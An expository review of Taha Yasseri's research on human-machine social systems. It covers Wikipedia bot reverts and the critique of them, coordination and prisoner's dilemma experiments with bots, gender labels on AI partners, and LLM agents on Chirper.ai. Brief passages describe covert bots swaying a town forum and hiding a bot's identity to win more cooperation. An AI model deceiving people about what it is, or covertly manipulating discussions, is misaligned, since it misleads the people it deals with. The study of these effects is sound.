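# Taha Yasseri's research on collective intelligence in groups of humans and machines

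## Humans and machines as one social system

Taha Yasseri studies how groups of people behave when some of the participants are machines, such as bots that edit an encyclopedia alongside volunteers, AI partners in a cooperation game, or language models that feed answers into a team's discussion. He trained as a physicist and wrote his doctorate at the University of Göttingen on the patterns that form on surfaces under ion bombardment. He later applied the methods of complex-systems physics, which explain large patterns by many small interactions, to data about people. He was a senior research fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute and then a professor of sociology at University College Dublin. Since August 2024 he has held a chair shared by Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin, and he directs their joint Centre for the Sociology of Humans and Machines (SOHAM).

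Workday, a company that sells software for managing staff and finances, is paying €2 million for Yasseri's chair at Trinity College Dublin (*Taha Yasseri named inaugural Workday Professor for Technology and Society*, 2024). The Irish Research Council funds his project ANNETTE ("Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Collective Intelligence") with public money through a Laureate Award. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner acknowledge both funders in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), the newest statement of the programme. In Katy Armstrong's *Prof. Taha Yasseri Interview*, Yasseri said that he gets industry data and insight from Workday while keeping the freedom to design, conduct and publicise his research independently, and that the company gets practical applications. Workday has a commercial interest in the subject, because it builds AI into its products and Yasseri has run experiments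 on how people judge AI managers, though much of his earlier work predates its funding.

### From human-machine networks to a sociology

The idea started as a design problem, because software designers had good methods for studying one user at one screen but far less guidance on building for many people and devices. The HUMANE project, funded by the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, set out to help them. The Oxford Internet Institute describes its aim as classifying networks of humans and machines by features such as trust, motivation, responsibility and privacy, and turning the classification into tools for developers and policymakers. Yasseri worked on the project at Oxford with Milena Tsvetkova, a sociologist now at the London School of Economics.

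In *Human-Machine Networks*, Eide, Pickering and colleagues (2016), including Yasseri and Tsvetkova, produced a first version of a framework that describes these networks on eight scales. Two scales describe how much the actors can do in the network, one for humans and one for machines. Two describe interactions: the strength of ties between people and how much people rely on the machines. Another two describe the network's size and geographical spread. The last two describe behaviour, covering how far one participant's work depends on another's and whether organisation comes from above or below. A design team scores its own system, looks for existing networks with a similar profile, and borrows what worked there.

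They tried this on eVACUATE, a system for guiding crowds to safety, and found that it needed two profiles. During routine monitoring, both people and machines do little, and strangers in the crowd hardly connect. In an evacuation, the system may add phones and signs, people start to depend on each other, and their ties become strong. The software engineers they consulted broadly agreed with the profiles but thought the profiles lacked a measure of how far machines depend on, or at least interact with, other machines.

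The project's large literature survey had the same gap, by choice. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Human-Machine Networks*, which reached its final journal form in 2017, selected articles systematically by keyword and sorted them under eight types of network:

- public-resource computing, where volunteers lend idle computers
- crowdsourcing
- web search engines
- crowdsensing, where phones and sensors gather data
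- online markets
- social media
- multiplayer games and virtual worlds
- mass collaboration, as on Wikipedia

Tsvetkova and colleagues drew machines as a single node where participants perceive them as one unit. Their definition also requires the machines to transform or influence what passes through them, so a telephone network does not qualify. The combination of humans and machines must also produce synergy, an effect greater than the combined effort of the individual participants.

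Tsvetkova and Yasseri returned to the subject with Niccolo Pescetelli and Tobias Werner in *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a 2024 review in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Trinity College Dublin's *Time to reboot how we think about human and machine interactions* calls Tsvetkova the lead co-author, so the framework that follows is not Yasseri's alone.

The review dropped synergy from the definition. It defines a human-machine social system as a network of interacting humans and machines whose collective outcome nobody could work out from the behaviour of the humans alone or the machines alone. This covers a market crash as well as an encyclopedia. The change is an improvement, because requiring synergy settles in advance whether machines help a group. The review also fully includes interaction between machines, which had previously been simplified. By then Yasseri, Tsvetkova and two co-authors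 had published their study of Wikipedia bots that undid one another's edits over long periods.

Tsvetkova now continues this idea in her own project, HUMANET. According to the European Research Council's *Bots, amplification and system-wide effects* (2025), the project uses online laboratory experiments, simulations, field studies and comparisons of whole communities, and will focus next on Reddit.

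### Machines, crowds and collective intelligence

In this research, a machine is any algorithm, bot, robot or AI agent that acts with some autonomy among people, including trading programs and driverless cars. A bot is a software agent that acts through an account or a player's seat. Yasseri (2024), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, treats "internet robot", "algorithm" and "AI agent" as names for the same basic thing, an algorithm-driven agent that interacts with people, other bots and the information on a platform. A bot need not be intelligent, so a short script that fixes broken links counts, as does a language model that argues on a forum. A hybrid group has both humans and machines as members.

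Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish the wisdom of crowds from collective intelligence by whether the group's members interact. If visitors to a fair each guess the weight of an ox without conferring, and their guesses are averaged, that is the wisdom of crowds. It works because independent errors partly cancel. If 100 visitors guess with equally large, independent errors and no common bias, the typical error of the average is a tenth of one visitor's. Adding more visitors does not reduce a bias they all share.

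Collective intelligence is the ability that arises when people work on a problem together. The editors of an encyclopedia article, for example, read each other's paragraphs, object, divide up the work and change their minds. Cui and Yasseri describe such a process as interdependent and adaptive, whereas an aggregated judgement, such as the average of a crowd's guesses, is static and immediate. They acknowledge that the literature disagrees about where the border lies (some researchers have studied crowds whose members see one another's guesses, for instance), and they use "collective intelligence" for both in the rest of their paper. The distinction is still useful for thinking about machines. If everyone in a crowd consults the same model, they may make the same errors, which makes the average worse. In a team that talks, a machine can also do harm by changing who listens to whom.

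### Why a hybrid group turns out differently

The 2024 review gives three reasons why groups that include machines have different outcomes from groups of only humans. Machines behave differently from people. Interactions that involve a machine, whether with a person or another machine, differ from those between people. The presence of machines also changes how people treat each other.

In a hypothetical example, a few hundred residents are arguing on their town's discussion forum about a proposed tram line, and somebody has secretly added twenty bots that post against it. Research cited in the review supports several of the steps in this example.

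The bots do not get tired or bored. They post at four in the morning, answer the fortieth comment as promptly as the first, and do not yield to a good argument unless programmed to. Tsvetkova, Yasseri, Pescetelli and Werner call some such traits superhuman, such as speed and a tolerance for tedium, and others non-human, such as resisting peer influence, failing to reciprocate and acting at random. These traits can help or harm. The persistence that wears down the tram's supporters would be welcome in a bot that removes spam. Even if residents react to the bots as they would to people, the thread differs from one with twenty more human opponents because some of its participants cannot be persuaded.

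People who don't know they are dealing with bots argue with them as they would with other people, taking offence and spending time on replies. Tsvetkova told the European Research Council that a compliment that motivates people when it comes from a human can seem patronising or empty from an obvious bot, and that influence can reverse completely once people learn its source. People who discover they were arguing with bots may therefore reject the bots' sound points along with the bad ones. Yasseri and colleagues add that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

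People don't always avoid a known bot, though. On Reddit, openly automated accounts post jokes and haiku, and studies cited in the review found that users' direct replies took on the mood and wording of the bots' posts. The bots on the tram forum also interact with one another. If two of them have a rule to answer any post that mentions the tram, each will trigger the other, and the exchange may push the topic to the top of the page without any resident taking part or anyone having planned it.

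The last effect takes place entirely between humans. Supporters of the tram open the page, see what looks like a hostile majority, and keep quiet, so other supporters see fewer allies and go quiet too. Social scientists call this the spiral of silence, and the review mentions it as a way for bots to amplify a marginal view by changing people's confidence to express their opinions, without changing the opinions themselves. Suspicion could do further damage if residents begin to dismiss real neighbours as fakes, and deleting the bots would not necessarily repair any of this.

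Experiments have found evidence of such indirect effects, some of them benign. In small teams that worked with a robot, the robot's spoken admissions of vulnerability made the humans more likely to admit mistakes, console their teammates and laugh together. The experimenters compared one robot with another, so their result shows that a machine's behavior can affect how teammates treat one another, but not whether the team would have done as well with another person in the robot's place.

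### Five situations, from markets to group decisions

The review groups its evidence by five kinds of interaction between humans and machines. In competition they pursue conflicting gains, in coordination they need their actions to fit together, and in cooperation they make sacrifices for a common benefit. In contagion, opinions, behaviour or emotions spread from one member to the next. In collective decision-making, the group combines individual opinions into a choice or a solution. Yasseri and his co-authors gathered the findings on markets and social media below from other researchers.

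The main example of competition is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell at great speed to exploit a mispricing before it disappears. This usually reduces short-term volatility, because the algorithms tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. They also react to the same public information in similar ways, so their trades are more correlated than those of human traders. In the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, the algorithms made the fall worse by amplifying the volatility, though they did not start it. A regulator who had tested any one of them alone could have found nothing wrong with it, because the danger came from how similar the algorithms were.

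The evidence on contagion comes largely from Twitter, now X, where an estimated 9 to 15 per cent of users are bots. These bots do not look influential. They attract fewer friends and followers than humans do, and in data from around the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, only 3 per cent of interactions ran from human to bot, compared with 19 per cent from bot to human. Another 76 per cent ran from human to human, and 2 per cent from bot to bot.

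The four reviewers nonetheless conclude that bots can have a large collective influence through persistence, placement and numbers. Simulations suggest that a pushy account alienates its followers, while a mild one keeps them and reaches their followers in turn, so a weak push on each person can carry a message further. The review links bots to polarisation in the 2016 US presidential election and the Brexit referendum, but it is hard to tell from online activity what voters would have thought without them. The review also includes a contrary finding that bots linked equally to true and false stories from low-credibility sites, while people preferred the false ones.

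The 2024 paper is a narrative review. It uses selected studies and examples to illustrate a pattern and does not pool results into an average effect. It can therefore show that trading algorithms sometimes calm a market and sometimes deepen a crash, but not how often each happens or how large the effect usually is. Readers also cannot check whether a different selection of studies would have led to a different conclusion. The paper's most general answer, that machines help when they counteract human weaknesses, is easier to use to explain an outcome than to predict one. Stubbornness in a bot counts as a remedy where people give up too soon and as a defect where they need to adapt, and the paper acknowledges that what helps in one context can hinder in another.

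The four cases the review covers at length (high-frequency trading, Twitter, Wikipedia and Reddit) leave abundant digital records, far more than a hospital ward team or a family with a care robot would. The review also describes the machines in these systems as relatively simple, with little advanced AI. That description soon became outdated as bots built on language models spread.

Yasseri and colleagues wrote another narrative review in 2026, but it makes more careful distinctions. They distinguish an effect that persists after people leave the machine from a new social norm, which they argue also needs shared expectations and reinforcement over many encounters. They treat experiments on AI-only groups as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to test directly in mixed groups. They acknowledge that much of the research still pairs one human with one machine.

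## How bots interact with each other and with human editors

Social media sites record who likes and follows whom, but none asks users whom they dislike. Wikipedia's records come close to showing this. Its software keeps the versions of every page, so researchers can look for reverts, which are edits that undo earlier edits by restoring a previous version. A program computes a short fingerprint of the page's full text after each edit. If two fingerprints match, the later edit undid everything in between. The researcher then draws an arrow from the editor who restored the old version to the editor who first changed that version. This method works in any language and across millions of pages. It shows that an edit was undone but not why, which became the central issue in the later argument about bots.

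### How human disputes end, or don't

Yasseri and his co-authors first studied human editors. Yasseri reports in his handbook chapter that they found about 4.7 million reverts in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. Seniority affected many of the disputes. Experienced editors reverted less experienced ones several times in quick succession, while editors with similar experience tended to revert each other. Sometimes a third editor, usually far more experienced than the other two, defended the one who had been reverted.

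János Török, Yasseri and colleagues built a model in 2013 to explain why some disputes end and others don't. Each editor's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. When two editors meet, their opinions move closer together if they differ by less than a set tolerance. Otherwise the editors ignore each other. Everyone ends up at 0.5 if the tolerance is high, but if it is low the editors split into camps that never reconcile.

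The model then adds the article, which has its own position between 0 and 1, and a second tolerance, ε_A, for how far the text can be from an editor's opinion before the editor changes it. If the article is within that tolerance, the editor leaves it alone and shifts their own opinion towards it. For example, if ε_A is 0.3 and the article is at 0.5, an editor at 0.9 moves it to 0.65. An editor at 0.4 finds 0.65 tolerable and shifts upwards, even if the two editors would never have listened to each other directly. In the simulations, this indirect contact eventually brings everyone to agreement, although the agreed position need not be correct or match the average of the starting opinions.

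For a dispute to continue indefinitely, the model also needs turnover among editors. If old editors leave and newcomers arrive with random opinions, the article may never settle. A sensitive topic makes this worse by lowering ε_A, and a news event can restart a dispute by bringing in more editors. The English article on anarchism has had no peaceful period, while the one on the bombing of Dresden settled after a tense period. In the model, locking a page calms it by reducing turnover. Less intuitively, banning editors with extreme opinions delays consensus. Török and colleagues tuned the model's parameters until it reproduced the observed histories, so the match shows that these factors are enough to produce such disputes, but not that real disputes arise this way.

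### Bots that undid each other's work

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Yasseri, the corresponding author, applied the revert method to bots. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in February 2017, and it drew wide press coverage. The data cover 13 language editions of Wikipedia from January 2001 to 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. The team confirmed 1,549 bots among 6,627 suspected accounts and linked each bot to its human owner.

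Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while humans reverted other humans about 3 times each. But bots make far more edits. Reverts of other bots made up about 0.2 per cent of the English bots' edits, whereas reverts between humans made up 7.9 per cent of human edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the higher count does not mean bots fight more than people.

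Successive reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, while those between two humans clustered around gaps of two minutes, a day and a year. Bots work through articles systematically and have to space out their edits, whereas people can get live alerts about the pages they care about. Disputes between bots also lasted longer, sometimes for years, because they did not end, as human disputes can, when someone lost interest or forgave the other. Bots were also more likely to revert each other in turn. On English Wikipedia, 46 per cent of bot pairs had at least one reciprocated revert, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs.

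Yasseri adds a third contrast, that bots ignore seniority and apply their instructions to a veteran's edit as they would to a beginner's. This is plausible for any single rule-following program, but there is little data to support it. The supplement to the 2017 paper states the opposite, that senior bots tend to revert junior ones, just as senior humans do. That claim is based on a weak negative correlation between the edit counts of the two parties (−0.02 for English bots). A negative correlation means only that reverts tend to occur between editors of unequal experience. It doesn't show which editor reverted the other, so it supports neither claim.

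Bots on Portuguese Wikipedia reverted other bots 185 times each on average, compared with 24 times on German Wikipedia, mostly because the Portuguese bots edit more. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that the gap disappears once they account for this difference in activity. Their table puts bot-bot reverts at 0.4 per cent of bot edits in German and 0.6 per cent in Portuguese. English, with 105 reverts per bot, has the lowest percentage of all. Yasseri's chapter nevertheless treats the roughly sevenfold gap between German and Portuguese as a sign that the same technology behaves differently in different cultural settings.

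*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) reconstructs a small case in which two harmless bots repeatedly undid each other's edits. Mathbot kept alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics. It wrote each link in a long form that gave the target page and the visible label separately, even when the two were identical. FrescoBot tidied links by shortening any whose target and label were identical, and every month or two it shortened Mathbot's. Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The bots made 41 back-and-forth reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. Their developers had no real disagreement about the lists, and readers would have seen the same text either way. A developer fixed the problem after somebody raised it on a discussion page.

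### Was it conflict at all?

Stuart Geiger, an ethnographer at Berkeley, and Aaron Halfaker, a research scientist at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, doubted that cases like Mathbot's were typical. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years, so they had a stake in its reputation but also knew enough to work out what a given bot was doing. They accepted that bots revert each other in large numbers and asked what the reverts were for.

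Their opening example is Addbot, which removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from English Wikipedia in March 2013. The community had moved the links between language editions to a central database, Wikidata, and had approved Addbot to delete the old copies. By the revert measure, Addbot was still the most aggressive bot on record.

Press coverage had portrayed another pair, Xqbot and DarknessBot, as antagonists. Both repair double redirects, which arise when one forwarding page leads to another. In 2009 a human editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and Xqbot updated a forwarding page to match. Seven months later another human removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the forwarding page back. DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert, although both bots were running the same code to do the same task.

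Geiger and Halfaker built a new dataset to see how common such cases were, because the original lacked the details they needed. It covers seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and contains 561,936 bot-bot reverts in articles. The median revert undid an edit that was 62 days old. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on that page, and only about 1.5 per cent of the reverts were part of exchanges of more than two reverts on the same page.

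This last result also changes how to interpret the earlier finding that bots reciprocate. Tsvetkova and colleagues pooled each pair's reverts across the whole encyclopedia. Two bots that do the same task will overwrite each other's old work on thousands of pages, and which bot goes first varies. When pooled, these reverts look like a slow, evenly matched conflict.

Geiger and Halfaker then sorted the reverts by purpose, applying more than 60 search patterns to the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. They also checked random samples of the actual changes by hand. Double redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8 per cent of the bot-bot reverts in articles. Much of the rest was also routine, such as one bot adding a notice that a page is locked and another removing it when the lock expires. They estimated that conflict made up at most 4 per cent of the reverts, and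 probably about 0.5 per cent, or some 3,000 reverts. In every real conflict they examined, Wikipedians had already found and resolved the problem.

The 0.5 per cent figure depends on counting only repeated reverts by the same pair of bots on the same page within 180 days, and on treating all link maintenance as harmless. The edit summaries can also mislead, because they describe what the developer meant the bot to do. In July 2016, CyberBot II's summaries described its edits as rescuing sources when a bug was making it delete them. AnomieBOT kept restoring the references, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. Geiger and Halfaker also know the English edition much better than the others. Still, even their cautious upper estimate of 4 per cent gives little support to the idea that Wikipedia is full of fighting bots.

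A narrower claim still holds, which is that simple programs with compatible goals can conflict because of their rules alone, sometimes for years before anyone notices. The claim that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate is weaker, because English Wikipedia has had a committee that reviews each bot's task since about 2004. The original team had already said that most reverts came from bots handling links between languages. They believed this conflict had ended when Wikidata took over the job in 2013, four years before *PLOS ONE* published the paper.

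In their 2024 review, *A new sociology of humans and machines*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and their co-authors adopted much of the critics' reading, describing bot reverts as routine, productive maintenance or as a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. Yet Yasseri's handbook chapter again presents the reverts as conflict and does not cite the replication. In LSE's *How can we understand AI?*, Tsvetkova also retells the 2017 finding without the correction.

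### Human editors and the bots beside them

Human editors on Wikipedia mostly deal with bots that police them. *A new sociology of humans and machines* reports that editors who object to such a bot usually attack the rule it enforces rather than the particular penalty, which suggests that they see the bot as an extension of its owner. Geiger and Halfaker likewise argue that researchers should treat a bot and its developer as one unit. They also mention a more troubling effect from earlier studies, in which anti-vandalism bots reverted newcomers' first contributions.

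Running a bot may also affect how an editor works with other people. Yasseri's chapter reports that collaboration between two human editors becomes diluted once one of them starts running a bot. The finding comes from *The impact of bots on human collaboration based on observational data*, by Vedres, Vasarhelyi, Yasseri, Li and Stark, which the chapter lists as forthcoming. The chapter gives no sample size or effect size, so we can't tell from it how much collaboration is lost.

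The data are observational, so the bot may not be the cause. Editors probably often start using a bot when they move from writing articles to maintaining them, and that change would weaken old partnerships anyway. A convincing test would need to compare these pairs with similar pairs in which neither editor started a bot, over the same period.

*When Bots Join the Team* (2026), a study of open-source software projects, suggests the opposite. From the month a project adopted a bot, signs of repeated engagement between participants rose and cascades of conflict fell. The study attributes this to the bot's predictability, which gives people something stable to organise around. However, projects may adopt bots just when they are becoming better organised, which could also explain these changes. Both findings could be right, because the earlier one concerns pairs of editors and this one concerns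 whole projects. A bot could take over the small jobs that kept two people in touch while making the project run more smoothly for everyone else.

### A network of AI agents

Unlike Mathbot, which could not pick up habits from FrescoBot, language-model agents might pick up habits from each other because they can respond to what other agents write. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) studied this in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, using data from Chirper.ai, a site like X on which every account is a chatbot. Humans write a short description of each agent, and the platform then runs the agent. The data cover about 70,000 agents and 140 million posts over a year from May 2023. The main analysis uses about 20,000 English-language agents.

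Every week another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each agent's posts from 0 (masculine-coded language) to 100 (feminine-coded). Individual scores fluctuated a lot, but in every week of the year agents followed others with similar scores far more than in randomised versions of the network. Sociologists call this tendency homophily.

Fadaei and colleagues then tried to separate two possible causes, that agents choose similar accounts to follow and that they grow more like the accounts they already follow. In the first eight weeks, each one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new follow by 17.5 per cent. This effect reversed slightly from week 17 to week 32 and returned towards the end of the year. Influence appeared only between weeks 33 and 48, when agents' language shifted modestly towards that of the accounts they followed.

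It is less clear how much of this has to do with gender. Fadaei and colleagues did not systematically analyse the topics of the posts, so agents that followed each other over a shared interest in gaming or fashion could look like a gendered group. The descriptions written by humans also gave the agents genders at the start, and the platform changed its underlying models around July 2023. The evidence for the grouping is solid, but the explanation that agents absorb gendered styles from human culture remains a conjecture.

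### Advice for platforms

Yasseri recommends that platforms where bots work alongside people adapt the bots to local culture, design them to support human contributors rather than replace them, make their workings transparent, and keep reviewing what they do. The first recommendation has the weakest support, because the gap between German and Portuguese bots shrinks so much once edits are counted. The second fits the finding by Vedres and colleagues, if that finding holds up.

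Wikipedia already practises transparency with its bots, which have their own accounts, approved tasks and owners who must answer complaints. These rules were written for fast, high-volume programs, which are easy to spot. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that edited at a human pace and volume until Wikipedia blocked it, and some editors doubted that it was a bot at all. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that in March 2026 editors barred text generated by language models from new and existing articles. They may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided a human reviews them and the model adds no content. Editors can apply the new guideline without knowing whether a person or an agent made an edit, but they still have to recognise generated text.

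The case for continuing review is the strongest. Floridi told David Sutcliffe, in *our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, that good mechanisms cannot ensure a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration. Wikipedia had such rules, yet Mathbot and FrescoBot still undid each other's links for two and a half years. Approving each bot's task separately does not reveal how it will interact with other bots. A platform could flag any pair of bots that keeps reverting each other on the same page within a few months, similar to the filter Geiger and Halfaker used to find genuine conflicts. Someone who knows the work would then have to check each case, because most bot reverts are maintenance.

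## Cooperation and coordination when a group member is a machine

The Wikipedia studies followed bots that were already at work. In an experiment, researchers choose who plays with a machine, how the machine behaves and what the players know about it. Yasseri's reviews rely on several such experiments by other researchers. His own experiments concentrate on the agent label, which tells participants that their partner is a human or an AI, whether or not that is true.

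### Help with coordination, and a hidden cost

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis (2017) tested bots on a coordination problem in which all the players had the same goal. Twenty players in a network each picked one of three colours, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their own neighbours. In some groups, three of the twenty players were bots. When these bots were in central positions and picked colours at random 10 per cent of the time, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6 per cent.

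Randomness helps because a group can get stuck. Suppose one clash remains, and neither of the two players involved can remove it without creating another. Both keep their colours, although the group could solve the puzzle if several people changed theirs. A random move briefly makes things worse but gives the neighbours a reason to try something else. The bots could not see the whole network and had no special skill at the puzzle.

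In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people in 150 pairs remotely drive robotic vehicles and work out, over repeated rounds, who would give way. Automatic braking made drivers more willing to yield, but automatic steering stopped them from developing reciprocity, and this effect persisted after the researchers switched it off. Letting the drivers talk didn't help, because those with automatic steering rarely talked.

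Yasseri and colleagues attribute this to automation removing chances to reciprocate. People learn to take turns by making small concessions that the other person can notice and return, and there are fewer concessions to return when a system handles the encounter. A test of the steering system that measured only how smoothly the cars passed each other would have missed this effect.

### Covert bots and disclosure

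Most of the research on cooperation uses games in which people's interests partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Yasseri's group used, both score 70 points if they cooperate and 30 if they both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator scores 100, and the cooperator gets the lowest possible score. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but if both defect, they score less than if both had cooperated. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices, which gives them a selfish reason to cooperate.

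Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to study bots whose human partners don't know they are machines. Participants played with a human or a bot, and the researchers told them either the truth or a lie about which it was. Comparing the four combinations let the researchers separate how well the bot played from how people reacted to being told their partner was a bot. The bots drew more cooperation than human partners did, but this advantage disappeared when participants were told they were playing with a bot.

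Other researchers have repeatedly found the same reaction, called the machine penalty, in which people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. This gives anyone who runs a bot a reason to hide what it is. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* that such concealment conflicts with the transparency that many codes of AI ethics require.

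Disclosing that an agent is a machine may not always reduce cooperation so much. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds with a new partner each time and exchanged messages before each choice. They knew whether each partner was a human or a language-model agent. People cooperated about as much with agents designed to act fairly as with humans, but less with agents designed to be selfish or always cooperative. An agent that always cooperates may be too easy to exploit. If so, designers have more to gain from making an agent's cooperation depend on how people treat it than from hiding that it is a machine.

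### Exploiting a machine partner

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, tested whether a gender label changes how people treat an AI. The 402 participants, all in the UK, each played ten one-off prisoner's dilemmas, supposedly with a different partner every time. In eight of these rounds, the screen described the partner as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The partners were fictitious and a computer picked their responses at random, so any difference in how participants behaved came from the labels.

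Participants cooperated with 50.7 per cent of supposed humans and 47.8 per cent of supposed AIs. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.105), so Bazazi and colleagues did not find an overall machine penalty. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) cites the study once, incorrectly, as evidence that people cooperate less with AI, and once, correctly, as having found no significant difference.

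The result doesn't show that people treat humans and AIs alike. The test treats 3,216 choices as independent, although each person made eight of them. Comparing each person's choices towards humans with their choices towards AIs would use the design better, and could raise or lower the p-value. Some players may also have suspected that the "humans" were fake, despite short artificial waits between rounds, and this would have narrowed the gap. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the gender labels made the AIs seem more human. Testing this would require a comparison with AIs without gender labels.

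The clearer finding is that people were more likely to exploit an AI than a human, and slightly less likely to defect against it out of distrust. Participants also predicted what their partner would do, so the researchers could distinguish exploitation (defecting against a partner you expect to cooperate) from distrust (defecting because you expect the partner to defect). Exploitation accounted for 29.9 per cent of defections against humans and 41.1 per cent of those against AIs. As a share of all rounds, exploitation was about 15 per cent against humans and 21 per cent against AIs, while distrust was about 35 per cent against humans and 31 per cent against AIs. These differences largely offset each other, so overall cooperation rates were similar.

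The partner's gender mattered much more than whether it was human. Participants cooperated with 58.6 per cent of partners labelled female and 39.7 per cent of those labelled male, and the pattern was similar for humans and AIs. The difference between humans and AIs was significant only for female partners, where participants cooperated with 62.2 per cent of women and 55.0 per cent of female AIs (p = 0.038). This is one of four such comparisons and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. According to the paper's summary, participants also distrusted male-labelled AIs more than men, but the detailed results don't support this. Distrust was a more common motive for not cooperating with men than with any other type of partner, and cooperation was almost the same for men (39.1 per cent) and male AIs (40.3 per cent).

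Yasseri's group has also found mixed results on whether people judge an AI manager more or less favourably when it is presented as female. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) had 556 people in the US solve a picture puzzle in teams of three. Each team had a manager described as human or AI and presented, with an image, as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager gave one member a £0.50 award, which was in fact assigned at random. Participants who missed out judged female managers more harshly, especially female AI managers. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) tested text and faces separately. When 1,157 participants read only a short description of an AI manager, its gender had no significant effect on any of six ratings, but a description that stressed competence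 softened the reactions of those who missed out on the award. In a second experiment, which used faces instead of text, participants rated feminine-looking AI managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, mainly when they had received the award.

### One bot among three people

Two-player games leave out much of what happens in a group, where people may respond to what everyone else is doing. Mutzner and colleagues therefore used a public goods game with three humans and one bot in each group. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. If a player contributed c tokens and the whole group contributed C, that player ended the round with 100 − c + 0.375C.

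If all four players contribute everything, the pool of 400 tokens grows to 600 and each player gets 150. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute, the pool of 300 grows to 450. Each contributor then ends the round with 112.5 tokens, and the free-rider, who also kept 100, ends with 212.5. Because each contributed token returns only 0.375 of a token to the player who contributed it, a player always earns more by keeping it. But if all four keep their tokens, each ends up with 100.

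The researchers described the fourth player as either human or AI. It followed one of three strategies unknown to the participants: it always contributed 100, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. After each round, players saw the group's total contribution and their own earnings, but not other individuals' contributions. The final sample had 236 participants.

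The data supported none of the predictions that Mutzner and colleagues had registered in advance. They expected people to contribute less with a supposed AI in the group. They also expected the fully cooperative bot to raise contributions, the matching bot to keep them moderate and the free-riding bot to lower them. They expected cooperative habits from the supposedly all-human groups to carry over more strongly into a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

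Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell gradually to 30 to 40 under both labels. Players showed conditional cooperation, giving more when the others had given more in the previous round, and the label made no significant difference to how strongly they responded. Mutzner and colleagues call group behaviour the strongest predictor, but in the model players' own previous contribution had a larger coefficient than the others' contributions (0.28 against 0.14). Beliefs about what others gave and what one ought to give were also similar under the two labels. In the survey afterwards, participants with a supposed AI partner reported slightly less pressure to meet the group's expectations, the only significant difference among the items that both groups answered.

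A study may fail to find a difference only because it was too small. Mutzner and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen margin, here 5 tokens in either direction. Contributions were an estimated 0.40 tokens higher in groups whose fourth member had the human label. The 90 per cent interval for the AI groups ran from 3.75 tokens below the human-labelled groups to 2.95 above, which is inside the margin.

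They call this result "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that the same norms of cooperation guided people whichever label the fourth player had, as long as the players saw only anonymous totals. They do not claim that people trust an AI as much as a person or regard it as a moral equal.

### How firm the equivalence is

The preregistration did not include the equivalence test or its margin. The model also allows for differences between participants but not between groups, although three people who react to one another for ten rounds are not independent observations. Mutzner and colleagues count about 40 independent observations for each combination of label and strategy, but these are 40 people in only about 13 groups. By a rough calculation, the interval would extend beyond 5 tokens if contributions within a group had a correlation of about 0.44 or more. Ignoring the groups makes the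 result look more precise than it is, but accounting for them would not necessarily overturn it.

A bigger concern is that the model could understate the effect of the AI label. It predicts each contribution partly from the previous round, so it has to leave out the first round, when players know the label but have not yet seen how the group behaves. It also holds earlier contributions constant. If the label made people give less at the start and the group stayed at that lower level, the model would count much of the shortfall as an effect of those earlier contributions, not of the label.

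The equivalence test appears to rest on the same model. A simple comparison of participants' average contributions avoids the problem but is less precise. Given the spread that Mutzner and colleagues report, its 90 per cent interval would extend about 4.5 tokens either side of the estimate, even if all 236 people had played independently. The averages could then differ by at most about half a token and still pass the test. The experiment makes a large label effect unlikely, but the evidence for equivalence within 5 tokens is weaker than it appears from the published test.

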